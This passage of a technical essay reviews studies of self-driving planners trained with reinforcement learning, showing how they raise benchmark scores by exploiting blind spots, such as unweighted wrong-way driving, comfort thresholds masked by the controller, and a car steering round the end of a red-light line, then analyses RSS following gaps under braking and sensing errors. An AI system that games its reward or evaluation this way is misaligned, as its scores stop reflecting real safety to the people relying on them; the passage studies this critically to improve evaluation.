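In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to planners when engineers optimise them for such scores. They divide scoring into four stages. Execution turns the planner's requested path into motion. Measurement computes quantities from that motion, such as its peak acceleration. Mapping turns each quantity into a subscore, often 0 or 1, and aggregation combines the subscores into a total.

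For example, suppose a planner requests a path that wobbles from side to side. The simulated controller smooths the path as it steers, so the car wobbles less than the planned path. The simulator measures the car's accelerations, which are all within the limits, and gives a comfort mark of 1, so the wobble does not affect the final score.

In most of their tests, the score is NAVSIM's:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

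Two plans that pass every test, with progress marks of 0.8 and 0.9, score 0.917 and 0.958. Reducing the time to collision (TTC) from 3 s to 1 s does not change either score. A planner that could raise its progress mark by 0.1 by driving closer to other cars would therefore raise its overall score by about 0.04, as long as its TTC stayed above the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues express this with the chain rule. The effect of a behaviour on the score is the slope of its subscore multiplied by the weight of that subscore in the total. The weight is zero if the score omits the behaviour, and the slope is zero if the behaviour is within a passing region. Execution can also remove a difference before the simulator measures it.

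Zhu and colleagues tested each of these blind spots separately. NAVSIM's original score records driving against the traffic but gives it no weight. To test this, they made 42 pairs of plans with the same speeds and nearly the same progress. In each pair, one plan followed the route and the other went in the wrong direction, for an average of 8.8 m. The average scores differed by 0.00002. When they recalculated the scores with wrong-way driving as a disqualifying fault, the difference was about 0.8.

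A study of the passing regions used a planner that proposes 800 candidate plans per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several plans tied for the highest score, with an average of 147 in each tie. Peak sideways acceleration among tied plans could range from about 1 to 6.3 m/s², so choosing by score alone does not favour the gentler plans.

They smoothed a wobbly planner's positions before the simulator executed them. This removed at least 70% of the variation in heading and changed the average score by less than 0.01.

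### Before and after reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues then compared published planners before and after optimisation. In most pairs, the earlier version had learned by imitating human drivers and the later one had been trained with RL on a driving score. The DiffusionDrive pair is a looser comparison because its second version may differ in other ways.

| Planner | Score | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) | Gap between plan and motion |
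|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.58 → 0.89 m |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.58 → 0.98 m |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.56 m |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.58 → 1.24 m |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.75 m |

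Lane keeping is the share of scenes in which the car does not stray more than half a metre from the lane's centre for two seconds, outside intersections. Heading jitter measures how unevenly the planned path turns. The last column gives the largest distance in each scene between the car's planned position and where the simulated controller took it, averaged over scenes.

ReCogDrive-2B's score rose by 0.042, but it kept to its lane less often and its plans became much more uneven. Its peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². The controller damped most of the increase, so the higher planned acceleration lowered the score little, if at all.

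NoRD shows that optimising a score with thresholds doesn't always make driving worse or faster. It improved on nearly every measure, including direction and lane keeping. Its gain came mainly from avoiding disqualification, as the share of scenes without a serious fault rose from 82% to 92%. In the scenes it passed, its progress hardly changed and its average planned speed fell by 0.16 m/s.

NoRD started from a much lower score, so it had plenty of ordinary mistakes to correct. It also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have prevented it from choosing strange plans. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested that explanation.

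Adding the missing behaviours to the score helps in some cases. TOAD leaves the planner's weights alone and searches for a higher-scoring plan during the drive. With the original score, a single round of search reduced how often the candidate with the highest predicted score drove in the right direction, from 0.94 to 0.91. With a newer score that includes direction, TOAD's compliance rose slightly. The two versions also differ in other respects, so the change in the score may not fully explain the improvement.

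ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive gained less from their training when evaluated on a harder test with the newer score. This test includes altered starting positions and checks whether consecutive plans produce consistent motion. ReCogDrive-2B passed the consistency check in 76% of the original scenes before RL and 33% after. The overall scores of all three planners stayed about the same, while NoRD's rose by 0.079.

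### Moving inside the passing region

Plan-R1, a planner tested in nuPlan, was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that used a pass/fail comfort test and no further penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This training raised its overall score from 0.855 to 0.889 in replayed traffic and from 0.810 to 0.877 in traffic that reacts to the car. Its average peak jerk along the road also rose, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in replayed traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ in reactive traffic.

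This fits the theory that optimisation can use up the room a threshold leaves, but it is a weak example of settling at the limit, because the average peak jerk after training was still only about a quarter of the 4.13 m/s³ that nuPlan allows. Similarly, in difficult scenes, the new and old versions of DiffusionDrive and human drivers all used about a third of the comfort limit they came closest to, after the controller had smoothed their plans.

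The likely reason is that a rough ride doesn't itself raise the score. Jerk can rise as a side effect of other improvements, and it stops rising when those improvements no longer require it. A following gap would likewise shrink only as far as other improvements required if closing it didn't itself raise the score.

None of these diagnostics measures the gap to another car. Zhu and colleagues report TTC only as a pass rate, even in their appendices, and give no following distances. In replayed traffic, Plan-R1's TTC pass rate was 0.901 before RL and 0.902 after. Its apparent rise in reactive traffic was too uncertain to count as a change. The planner could have halved or doubled its usual following gap without affecting these figures.

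The study is therefore good evidence that a score can rise while lane keeping, direction and smoothness get worse, but not that the planners followed other vehicles more closely. Testing that would require measuring the gaps in the recorded drives before and after RL.

### When the gain becomes a loss

In the tests above, a simulated controller and a simple model of the car carried out each plan. Zhu and colleagues also used a second arrangement, called playback, which puts the car exactly where the plan says it should be. They ran each planner under both arrangements in the same 288 scenes. Each run lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second, and the other vehicles replayed recorded movements. The table shows how much each planner's score changed after optimisation:

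| Planner | With a simulated controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

After RL, ReCogDrive-2B's score rose from 0.580 to 0.798 with the controller but fell from 0.688 to 0.452 with playback. Whether RL seems to have made the model much better or much worse therefore depends on which of the two the test uses.

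Qwen-Drive's failures show how this can happen. In an earlier playback test, more than 80% of its plans after RL had the car slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car followed only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan usually replaced the slowdown with a higher speed. At one junction, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. In the comparison between playback and the controller, each new plan raised the previous plan's speed for the same moment by an average of 2.2 m/s with playback and 0.6 m/s with the controller.

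RL raised the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 under playback, but lowered it from 66 to 27 with the controller. Qwen-Drive's TTC pass rate fell from 0.96 to 0.74 with playback and rose from 0.93 to 0.98 with the controller. Many cars also crashed or left the road in these scenes, so the pass rates are weak evidence of usual following gaps.

The gains under the controller are genuine, because real cars have controllers and engineers want planners that work well with them. The scenes were unusual, since the researchers who assembled them had selected cases where an earlier planner failed. Zhu and colleagues can't say which of the movements removed by the controller caused the reversal, or whether training favoured those movements because the controller hid them. When they kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole run, switching the arrangement hardly changed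 its score after RL, so replanning seems to matter a great deal.

The reversal shows that an improvement can depend on the conditions in which it was found. A planner that had learned to follow at the minimum permitted gap might similarly depend on the brakes and sensors it trained with, but this would need to be tested separately under changed conditions.

### Driving round a red light

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports a different kind of failure. The researchers, at the University of Tartu, trained planners by self-play, in which all the moving cars in the simulation learn together. Their simulator used a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes and represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the intersection. A car received a penalty of up to 1 for crossing the line on red and a reward of 0.25 for each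 waypoint it reached along its route.

Sisask and colleagues then tested the planner in CARLA and reviewed 110 red-light violations by hand. In about 16% of them, the car moved into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the red line and entered the intersection. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so this manoeuvre would have avoided the penalty in training.

This is evasion, because the car passed the simulator's test while doing what the rule was supposed to prevent. A car that follows at exactly the permitted minimum, by contrast, obeys the rule, and a person watching would agree that it had kept the required gap.

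The two problems also need different remedies. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through an intersection on red, whichever lane the car uses, which would make the test match the rule. The test for the minimum gap already matches its rule, so the car's designers would have to change the minimum or give the planner a reason to keep a larger gap, such as a reward that grows with the margin.

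An envelope could also have loopholes. Suppose its software checked the following gap only against cars in the same lane, and assigned each car to a lane by the position of its centre. A planner could then steer its car until the centre was just across the lane marking, and close in on the car it had been following without breaching the minimum. Before anyone could call the planner compliant, they would need to check from a log of margins that it wasn't exploiting such loopholes.

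In the other 84% of the violations, the cars obeyed the red-light rule used in training but broke CARLA's. In training, a car was penalised for touching the stop line during a red light. CARLA also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it has fully entered the intersection.

Something similar could happen with a safety envelope. A planner that settles at 23 m under one set of RSS parameters would be in breach as soon as a regulator adopted the parameters that require 83 m. Even a small increase in the required distance would put it in breach, whereas a planner that normally keeps some extra room could still comply.

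The Tartu study also has a little evidence about side clearance. In a separate test on recorded American traffic, Sisask and colleagues reviewed 56 failures. In 18% the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it, in 14% its rear end hit the edge as it turned away, and in 13% it passed another vehicle with too little room. The reward penalised contact with a vehicle or the road edge and encouraged driving near the lane's centre, but it had no term for keeping a distance from other vehicles.

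We would expect those cases from planners that leave too little margin. But failures are a biased sample, since a car that hits the edge of the road must have been close to it. The study doesn't report how much room the cars left when nothing went wrong.

### Is the permitted minimum safe by definition?

There is a good argument against calling zero margin a Goodhart effect. The designers of an envelope choose the minimum gap because they consider it safe, and RSS includes a proof that its minimum gap is safe within its model. A planner that keeps exactly this gap does what the designers specified, and if they wanted 30 m, they should have set the minimum to that.

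This argument is right if the envelope's purpose is to define blame. After a crash, investigators need to know who broke the rules, and the minimum gap gives them a clear test. A car with 1 m more than the minimum gap and a car with 50 m more have both met their obligations. The margin isn't meant to measure anything here, so optimisation can't make it a worse measure.

But people also use staying inside an envelope as a stand-in for low risk. An operator may argue that a fleet will rarely crash because it never breaches its envelope. Whether that follows depends on how the cars drive inside the envelope and how often the envelope's assumptions fail in the real world.

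A benchmark that scores only at-fault crashes can miss some of the risk a planner creates. According to Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan doesn't count a crash as the planner's fault when a moving vehicle hits its car from behind, whereas CARLA does. The same crash can therefore lower a planner's score in CARLA but not in nuPlan, although the people in the car would be equally hurt. A planner that follows closely and has to brake hard might be hit from behind more often without lowering its nuPlan collision score.

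A simple calculation shows how compliance can stay the same while risk rises. Suppose that a car at zero margin crashes in 1 of every 1,000 emergency stops, because its brakes or sensors are sometimes worse than the envelope assumes, and that every extra 5 m of margin halves this risk. In a fleet of human-driven cars, equal numbers keep margins of 0, 10, 20 and 30 m. Their average risk is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) / 4 ≈ 0.33 crashes per 1,000 emergency stops

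A fleet of trained planners that all drive at zero margin has a risk of 1 crash per 1,000. Both fleets always comply with the envelope, but the planners crash three times as often as the human drivers. A regulator who concluded from the human drivers that a compliant fleet has 0.33 crashes per 1,000 would be wrong about the planners. This is a causal Goodhart effect, because the human drivers' caution produced both their compliance and much of their safety.

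The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. If the envelope covers nearly everything that can go wrong, the risk at zero margin may be so small that tripling it hardly matters. The designers could also answer that they had calculated the risk at zero margin from the start, without relying on data from human drivers. In that case, the planners' behaviour would not surprise them, and there would be no Goodhart effect even though the risk was higher than it needed to be.

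How far the objection succeeds therefore depends on the parameters and on what people infer from compliance. If zero margin means a gap of 83 m on the motorway, there seems to be little problem, except that the gap may hold up traffic behind. If it means 23 m, a car can be blameless under the envelope while following much more closely than most driving instructors would allow, and its compliance is poor evidence that it will rarely crash.

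## What driving at the minimum costs when conditions change

The extra risk of driving at zero margin depends on how often the envelope's assumptions fail and by how much. A car that follows at exactly the 23 m motorway minimum has no distance to spare, so even a small error can cause a collision if the car ahead makes an emergency stop.

### A small error at 23 m

In the 23 m example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and brake at 6 m/s². In the worst case, the follower accelerates during its 0.5 s response time, covering 15.4 m and reaching 31.5 m/s. It then takes another 82.7 m to stop. The leader stops in 75 m, so the exact minimum gap is 23.1 m.

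If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², its braking distance is 31.5² / (2 × 5) = 99.2 m. It then needs a gap of 39.6 m, which is 16.5 m more than it has.

When the follower starts braking, the gap has already shrunk to 21.9 m and the follower is 4.5 m/s faster than the leader. The leader is braking 1 m/s² harder, so the difference grows by 1 m/s every second. After t seconds of braking, the gap in metres is

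21.9 − 4.5t − ½t²

The gap reaches zero after 3.5 s. The follower is then moving at 14 m/s and the leader at 6 m/s, so they collide at a relative speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h).

A slow response has a similar effect. With good brakes but a response time of 0.8 s, the follower reaches 32.4 m/s and covers 25.0 m before it brakes, then needs another 87.5 m to stop. The minimum gap rises to about 37 m, and a follower only 23.1 m back hits the leader at 7.2 m/s.

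Much smaller errors also cause collisions. Each row below changes one thing for a car that believes it is at the 23.1 m minimum:

| Error | Gap needed | Relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| The true gap is 1 m shorter than measured | 23.1 m | 3.5 m/s |
| The follower brakes at 5.9 m/s² | 24.5 m | 4.1 m/s |
| The leader is really travelling at 29 m/s | 28.0 m | 5.5 m/s |
| The follower responds in 0.8 s | 37.4 m | 7.2 m/s |
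| The follower brakes at 5 m/s² | 39.6 m | 8.0 m/s |

The first missing metre matters so much because a braking car loses most of its speed in the second half of its stopping distance. A car braking at 6 m/s² is still moving at √(2 × 6 × 1) = 3.5 m/s, or 12 km/h, one metre before it stops.

A margin prevents the crash if it covers the error, but a shorter one may not even reduce the impact speed. With brakes that deliver 5 m/s², an extra 5 m of gap raises the relative speed at impact from 8.0 to 8.6 m/s, because the difference in speed has longer to grow before the cars meet. An extra 10 m gives 8.1 m/s, an extra 15 m gives 3.9 m/s, and an extra 16.5 m prevents the collision.

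### Grip, slopes and brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, an Intel-supported study by Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast, lists many ways these errors can arise. The follower's brakes may be worn, wet or overheated, and its tyres may be cold. The leader may have better brakes than the envelope assumes, or it may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it.

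A slippery road increases the minimum gap much more if only the follower loses grip than if both cars lose the same amount. If both can brake at only 3 m/s², the minimum rises from 23 to 31 m. If the leader can still brake at 6 m/s² and only the follower is limited to 3, it rises to 106 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how this could happen on a snowy road, where the leader brakes on a cleared tyre track and the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

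A 5% downhill gradient reduces a car's braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The effect largely cancels out if both cars are on the slope, but if the leader has already reached level ground, the follower needs another 7.5 m. Bends also reduce braking, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum gap for many combinations of braking ability, with both cars at 25 m/s and a response time of 0.5 s. These are some of their results:

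| Follower's braking | Leader brakes at 0.6–0.7 g | Leader brakes at 1 g or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 27 m | 72 m |
| 0.5–0.6 g | 39 m | 84 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 86 m | 132 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 682 m | 727 m |

Each figure covers the worst case in its range. The last column has no upper limit on the leader's braking, so its figures are the same as for a leader that stops instantly.

No single minimum gap suits all these conditions, since 727 m is far too long for a dry road and 27 m is far too short for ice. Koopman and colleagues also argue against choosing cautious values for everything, because the car might be safe but so timid that it annoys other road users.

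### Errors in measured distance and speed

An error in measured distance reduces the margin by the same amount, but an error in speed has a larger effect. At 30 m/s, overestimating the leader's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated minimum 4.9 m too short, and underestimating the car's own speed by 1 m/s makes it 5.8 m too short. A planner at zero margin would then breach the true minimum, but its log would not show this because it would contain the same wrong measurements.

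In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied a simulated cruise control that estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images. They collected 45 scenarios in which errors in these estimates made the car unsafe, some of them in rain or fog. Their correction uses a second neural network to work out which true positions could have produced each estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these, for example by assuming the car ahead is as close as it could plausibly be.

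This kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios and increased the average travel time in the corrected scenarios by only 2.8%. The car gets extra margin mainly when its camera is unreliable. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to the true position, which may have fallen outside the range the network predicted. All 45 scenarios were known failures, so the study doesn't show how often such errors cause trouble in ordinary driving.

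*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes PURSS, one of the extensions that build uncertainty into RSS itself. PURSS uses the perception system's confidence to set a lower bound on the probability that the permitted actions are safe, so the bound is only as reliable as the confidence estimate.

### Delay over a network

Dehler and colleagues have a test car that can send its route calculations to a remote server. To measure how long their system takes to respond, they made a dummy object appear in front of a simulated car and timed the reaction over 500 runs. To cover 99% of the results, they chose response times of 0.319 s with planning on board and 0.450 s with planning on the server.

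In the 23 m example, these response times would give minimum gaps of 14.6 and 20.7 m. Dehler and colleagues add a "guarded" state for gaps that are too short for the remote planner but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own planner before it has to respond. Preparing the onboard planner in advance cuts the switching time from 0.096 to 0.054 s, so the guarded state would cover gaps from 17.1 to 20.7 m.

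In simulation, the car spent less time using the remote planner in situations that RSS classes as dangerous than it did with two earlier methods. The method's rule and the measure of danger both came from RSS, so the result doesn't show that the method prevents crashes.

The researchers also made eight drives in traffic in the German city of Ulm. Seven times the car entered the guarded state and returned to the safe state without switching planners. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous, with the onboard planner already prepared, and four times it went straight from safe to dangerous. To make these situations more common, the researchers used a second car to provoke some of them and added 0.3 s to the response times.

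Without the added 0.3 s, the real car responds in about 0.49 s on board and 0.57 s with the server. These times are longer than in simulation because the real car also has to sense and detect objects. A planner that had learned to follow at 14.6 m in the simulator would therefore need 22.5 m on the road, even with all its planning on board.

The choice of a 99th-percentile response time also matters more at zero margin. Dehler and colleagues note that a system running ten times a second would exceed its assumed response time about once every ten seconds, and they consider this acceptable because the next cycle starts only 0.1 s later. But in the motorway example, each extra 0.1 s adds about 4.7 m to the minimum gap. A 5 m margin would cover that delay, but without any margin, the car's safety would depend on the car ahead not braking hard during a slow cycle.

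### A third car in the gap

Suppose a car 5 m long, also travelling at 30 m/s, moves into the middle of a 23 m gap, leaving 9 m in front of it and 9 m behind. Under RSS the merging driver is to blame, but the car behind now has to restore a safe gap.

If the merging car keeps its speed, the follower soon restores the minimum gap. It responds after half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² for about 0.4 s, which slows it to 27.6 m/s. At that speed, the minimum gap is only 9.5 m. But if the merging car brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as it merges, the follower hits it at 3 m/s, even if the follower was not accelerating.

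The brief braking also affects the next car back. If that car was also 23 m behind at 30 m/s, its minimum rises to about 35 m because the car in front has slowed down. It is now 12 m short and must brake hard too. A car following at 40 m wouldn't have to brake. So when every car drives at zero margin, a single cut-in can force a line of cars to brake one after another.

### Changing the minimum with the conditions

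Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, such as a dry, flat motorway or an icy hill, and calculating a separate minimum for each. RSS can then be used to prove safety within a region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right one. The car would use prior knowledge to identify it. For example, it could assume there is ice on a bridge in near-freezing weather before detecting any.

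*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) implements a version of this idea. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and describes them in words, uses the front camera's view to classify the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts these labels into a grip value and a visibility value. Low grip reduces the braking that the RSS formula assumes for the follower, and poor visibility adds distance.

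A conventional controller then drives within the resulting envelope. Yang and colleagues compared this system with one whose envelope always assumed a dry road and good visibility. In the hardest test, the car followed a leader that braked hard to a stop, with 18 runs in each condition:

| Condition | Runs completed safely, fixed envelope | Runs completed safely, adaptive envelope |
|---|---|---|
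| Dry, daylight | 100% | 100% |
| Wet, heavy rain at night | 94% | 100% |
| Snow, clear night | 50% | 100% |

In nearly all the failures on snow, the car left its lane because it braked and steered as if the road were dry. These failures look like the rear-end crashes in the motorway example, but the fixed gap was usually large enough to stop in.

Short gaps did contribute to other failures. A controller with no envelope completed only 1 of its 18 runs on snow. In some of the other runs it stopped too close to the vehicle ahead, and in some it slid out of its lane.

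A short gap also seems to have made one car lose steering control. On the wet road, a version of the adaptive system that adapted only to grip kept a shorter gap than a version that adapted only to visibility. The grip-only version had to brake harder when the leader stopped, which left too little grip for steering, and it lost its heading in one of 18 runs. The visibility-only version braked gently and completed every run. A small margin could plausibly cause failures other than rear-end crashes in this way, but the evidence is a single failed run.

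An adaptive minimum also introduces a new risk, that the model could misidentify the driving conditions. The model got all four labels right in 98.3% of its test images, but these came from the same simulator as its training images. If it mistook snow for dry tarmac, a planner with zero margin would follow other vehicles on snow at the minimum distance for a dry road.

### Stress tests of learned planners

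The work above mostly concerns hand-written controllers. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested learned planners under changed conditions, including CaRL, the planner trained by reinforcement learning on a reward with a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold. They compared CaRL with the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, two planners that imitate human drivers, and PLUTO, which adds hand-written rules to imitation.

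In one set of tests, they disturbed the acceleration and steering that each planner requested. Some of this noise was independent at every step. The rest drifted, so that an error in one direction typically lasted about half a second, like a gust of wind. In the other set, they ran the planners without retraining in 1,182 scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than in the usual nuPlan tests. These are the nuPlan scores out of 100 in replayed traffic:

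| Planner | Ordinary test | With the strongest drift | New cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL (RL) | 93.9 | 87.1 | 72.6 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.9 | 52.9 | 37.5 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.3 | 42.7 | 34.0 |

CaRL coped best with both changes, which counts against any simple claim that planners trained to maximise reward are fragile. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL learned to recover from mistakes because it made random moves during training. The walker trained with SARSA kept away from the cliff for a similar reason, so CaRL may also have learned to leave some margin.

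But CaRL led in the new cities mainly because it made more progress, covering 83% of the distance the human drivers did, while the other planners covered 36% to 50%. Its collision score of 89 was the same as PDM-Closed's. When the surrounding cars reacted to the planner, CaRL's collision score fell to 84, below PDM-Closed's 90 and PLUTO's 89.

The time-to-collision (TTC) results reveal little about margins here because the benchmark had lowered the threshold to 0.5 s. CaRL passed the TTC test in 78% of the new scenes and the human drivers in 91%. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed this threshold and several other limits because the human drivers' overall score had fallen from about 90 to 65 under the usual ones.

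Unlike the braking error in the motorway example, the noise also averages out to zero, so a car that brakes too weakly at one moment may brake too hard at the next. With the strongest drift, the average error over a five-second stop would typically be about 0.3 m/s². In the motorway example, brakes that manage 5 m/s² instead of 6 are too weak by 1 m/s² for the whole stop, so the error is always in the dangerous direction.

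The benchmark reports no following distances, so it can't show whether small margins caused the failures. The same is true of the earlier finding that some planners' gains reversed when a test placed the car exactly where its plan said. Only Yang and colleagues' tests on wet and snowy roads link failures to small margins, and the controllers they tested were hand-written, not learned. Researchers could look for the same link in learned planners by weakening the brakes or slowing the response by a fixed amount, then comparing crash rates for planners that usually keep different margins.

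### Training against the worst disturbance

Older research includes the disturbances in training. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy against an adversary that pushes the system towards its limits. The method finds the states from which the policy can stay safe whatever the adversary does, and keeps the policy within them.

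The simplest example is a point that moves along a line and must stay between two walls. The controller can accelerate or brake at up to 1 unit, and an adversary can push the point at up to 0.5. Without the adversary, a point moving towards a wall at speed 1 needs a distance of at least 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 to stop. With the adversary pushing it forwards, it can count on only 0.5 units of braking, so the minimum distance to the wall doubles to 1.

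Li and colleagues then tested the method on a cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone. Under the adversary's disturbances, their trained policies broke no limits, while two earlier methods broke them substantially. Without disturbances, all three performed about equally well. The adversary was trained against the new method, so it wasn't necessarily the worst opponent for the other two.

This approach makes the minimum margin larger but doesn't make the policy stay further from it. The policy still maximises reward inside the robust region, so it may settle at the new edge. That is much safer if the training covered the disturbance that occurs, but a disturbance larger than those in training could still cause a failure.

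### When the minimum already has room to spare

The strongest reply to these examples is that RSS already assumes that several bad things happen at once. A real emergency rarely includes all of them, and each one that doesn't happen leaves some extra margin.

In the 23 m example, the follower accelerates at 3 m/s² while the leader brakes. A car in steady traffic would normally hold its speed, and would then need a gap of only 15 m. The spare 8 m is enough for braking as weak as 5.4 m/s², but braking at 5 m/s² would require a gap of 30 m.

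A car has more room to spare if it can brake harder than the envelope requires. The required 6 m/s² may be only a comfortable rate, which is how *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) interprets b_min. If so, and the follower can brake at 8 m/s², it needs only 6.2 m behind a leader that brakes at 6 m/s². With the more cautious parameters, which assume that the follower brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s², the minimum is 83 m. A follower that could also brake at 8 m/s² would need 21 m, leaving 62 m to spare.

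| What happens, if the minimum is 23.1 m | Gap needed | Room to spare |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the formula assumes | 23.1 m | 0 m |
| The follower responds in 0.3 s | 13.7 m | 9.4 m |
| The follower doesn't accelerate first | 15.0 m | 8.1 m |
| The follower can brake at 8 m/s² | 6.2 m | 16.9 m |
| The leader brakes at only 4 m/s² | 3.9 m | 19.2 m |

The last row probably matters most. Even if a follower 23 m back accelerates briefly before braking, and can brake at only 5 m/s², it can stop safely unless the leader brakes at more than about 4.9 m/s². In ordinary braking, nobody would notice for years that the car's brakes were too weak.

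*ScenePilot* (2026) also calculates the physical limit, which assumes that cars brake as hard as they can with no reaction delay. This limit is zero for two cars with the same speed and brakes. The 23 m therefore allows only for the response time and the acceleration during it, not for a difference in brakes.

The spare room therefore depends on how b_min compares with the car's real braking limit. If b_min is well below the braking the car can achieve in almost any condition, driving with zero margin still leaves a good deal of protection. If b_min is close to the limit, the protection comes only from the other assumptions, and none of them is certain to help in a particular emergency. Designers can't avoid assumptions altogether. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* points out that nobody can guarantee future safety without making some about how other vehicles behave.

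### What a larger gap costs

Larger gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane carries 108,000 / (gap + 5) cars an hour. That gives about 3,900 cars at a gap of 23 m, 2,400 at 40 m and 1,200 at 83 m. Widening the gap from 23 m to 40 m reduces the lane's theoretical capacity by 38%.

A 40 m gap, however, is close to what human drivers already keep. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) found that human drivers on highways kept an average headway of 1.42 s, which is a gap of 43 m at 30 m/s. Automated cars at 40 m would therefore fit about as many vehicles into a lane as these drivers did. A 23 m gap could raise capacity beyond today's level, but only if most cars on the road followed that closely.

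For a single car, following 17 m further back delays arrival by only 0.6 s. If a planner gives up that margin to save 0.6 s, its reward must weight progress very heavily relative to spare room.

Better information can also shorten the gap. *An Efficient Safety-oriented Car-following Model for Connected Automated Vehicles Considering Discrete Signals* (2023) calculates safe gaps for cars that communicate by radio. Its average headways are about 17% more efficient than those of RSS at 40 km/h and 38% more efficient at 120 km/h. This gain depends on the radio delay being short, which is another assumption that can fail.

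Larger gaps may also invite other drivers to cut in, and the car then has to drop back again. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found that people cutting in front of other human drivers left a median of 9.6 m behind them. A 5 m car that left 9.6 m behind it in a 23 m gap would still have 8.4 m in front, so a 23 m gap wouldn't necessarily keep people out. Most of these cut-ins happened well below motorway speed, though, and drivers at 30 m/s may want more room.

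A car that keeps a wide gap can still be unsafe in other ways. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. Autoware followed other cars very cautiously and passed all 40 car-following tests without a collision. But it failed 8 of the 14 types of test. One of these involved pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, where it failed 79% of the tests. Its estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times that of human drivers.

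### Evidence from cars on public roads

Mobileye was already running RSS in its test fleet in 2019, according to Koopman and colleagues. But no public study appears to compare the gaps that deployed automated cars keep with the minimum an envelope would require. The closest data come from Dehler and colleagues' eight drives, which record only changes between safe, guarded and dangerous states, for a research car with artificially long response times.

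Alhuraish and colleagues used recordings from Waymo's deployed automated vehicles in several American cities to compare 706 cases of people cutting in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of people cutting in front of another human driver. The median gap they left to the car behind was 7.6 m for Waymo cars and 9.6 m for human drivers. In cases with similar speeds, the medians were 7.5 m and 9.3 m.

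People may be taking advantage of cars they expect to give way, or they may trust those cars to brake reliably. Either would be a problem for a planner at zero margin, since its training might not include such close cut-ins. But gaps below 5 m were less common in front of the Waymo cars, at 9% against 14%. In most cases the merging car was also going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment.

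The median of the smallest distance during each manoeuvre is 12.1 m for the Waymo cars, which is larger than the median gap on entry. The smallest distance in a manoeuvre can't be larger than the gap at any moment in it, so distance was probably measured differently for the two figures.

The other drivers also chose these gaps, so the gaps don't show what margin the Waymo cars usually keep. Whether the gaps fell below an RSS minimum depends on the parameters. The median speeds suggest a Waymo car at about 12.4 m/s behind a merging car at 14.4 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking rates of 6 m/s² for both cars, the minimum would be 5.6 m, and a gap of 7.6 m would leave a margin of 2 m. With braking rates of 4 m/s² for the Waymo car and 8 m/s² for the merging car, the minimum would be 18 m, and the same gap would be more than 10 m too short. The recordings track every vehicle ten times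 a second, so researchers could calculate the margin in each case and during the Waymo cars' ordinary following.

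## Training planners to keep more than the minimum

If a planner follows closely because its reward favours short gaps, changing the reward should change the gap. Training planners to keep extra margin therefore tests this explanation as well as the remedy. The cleanest test is to change one term of the reward, retrain the planner and measure the gap again.

### Rewards that peak at a chosen headway

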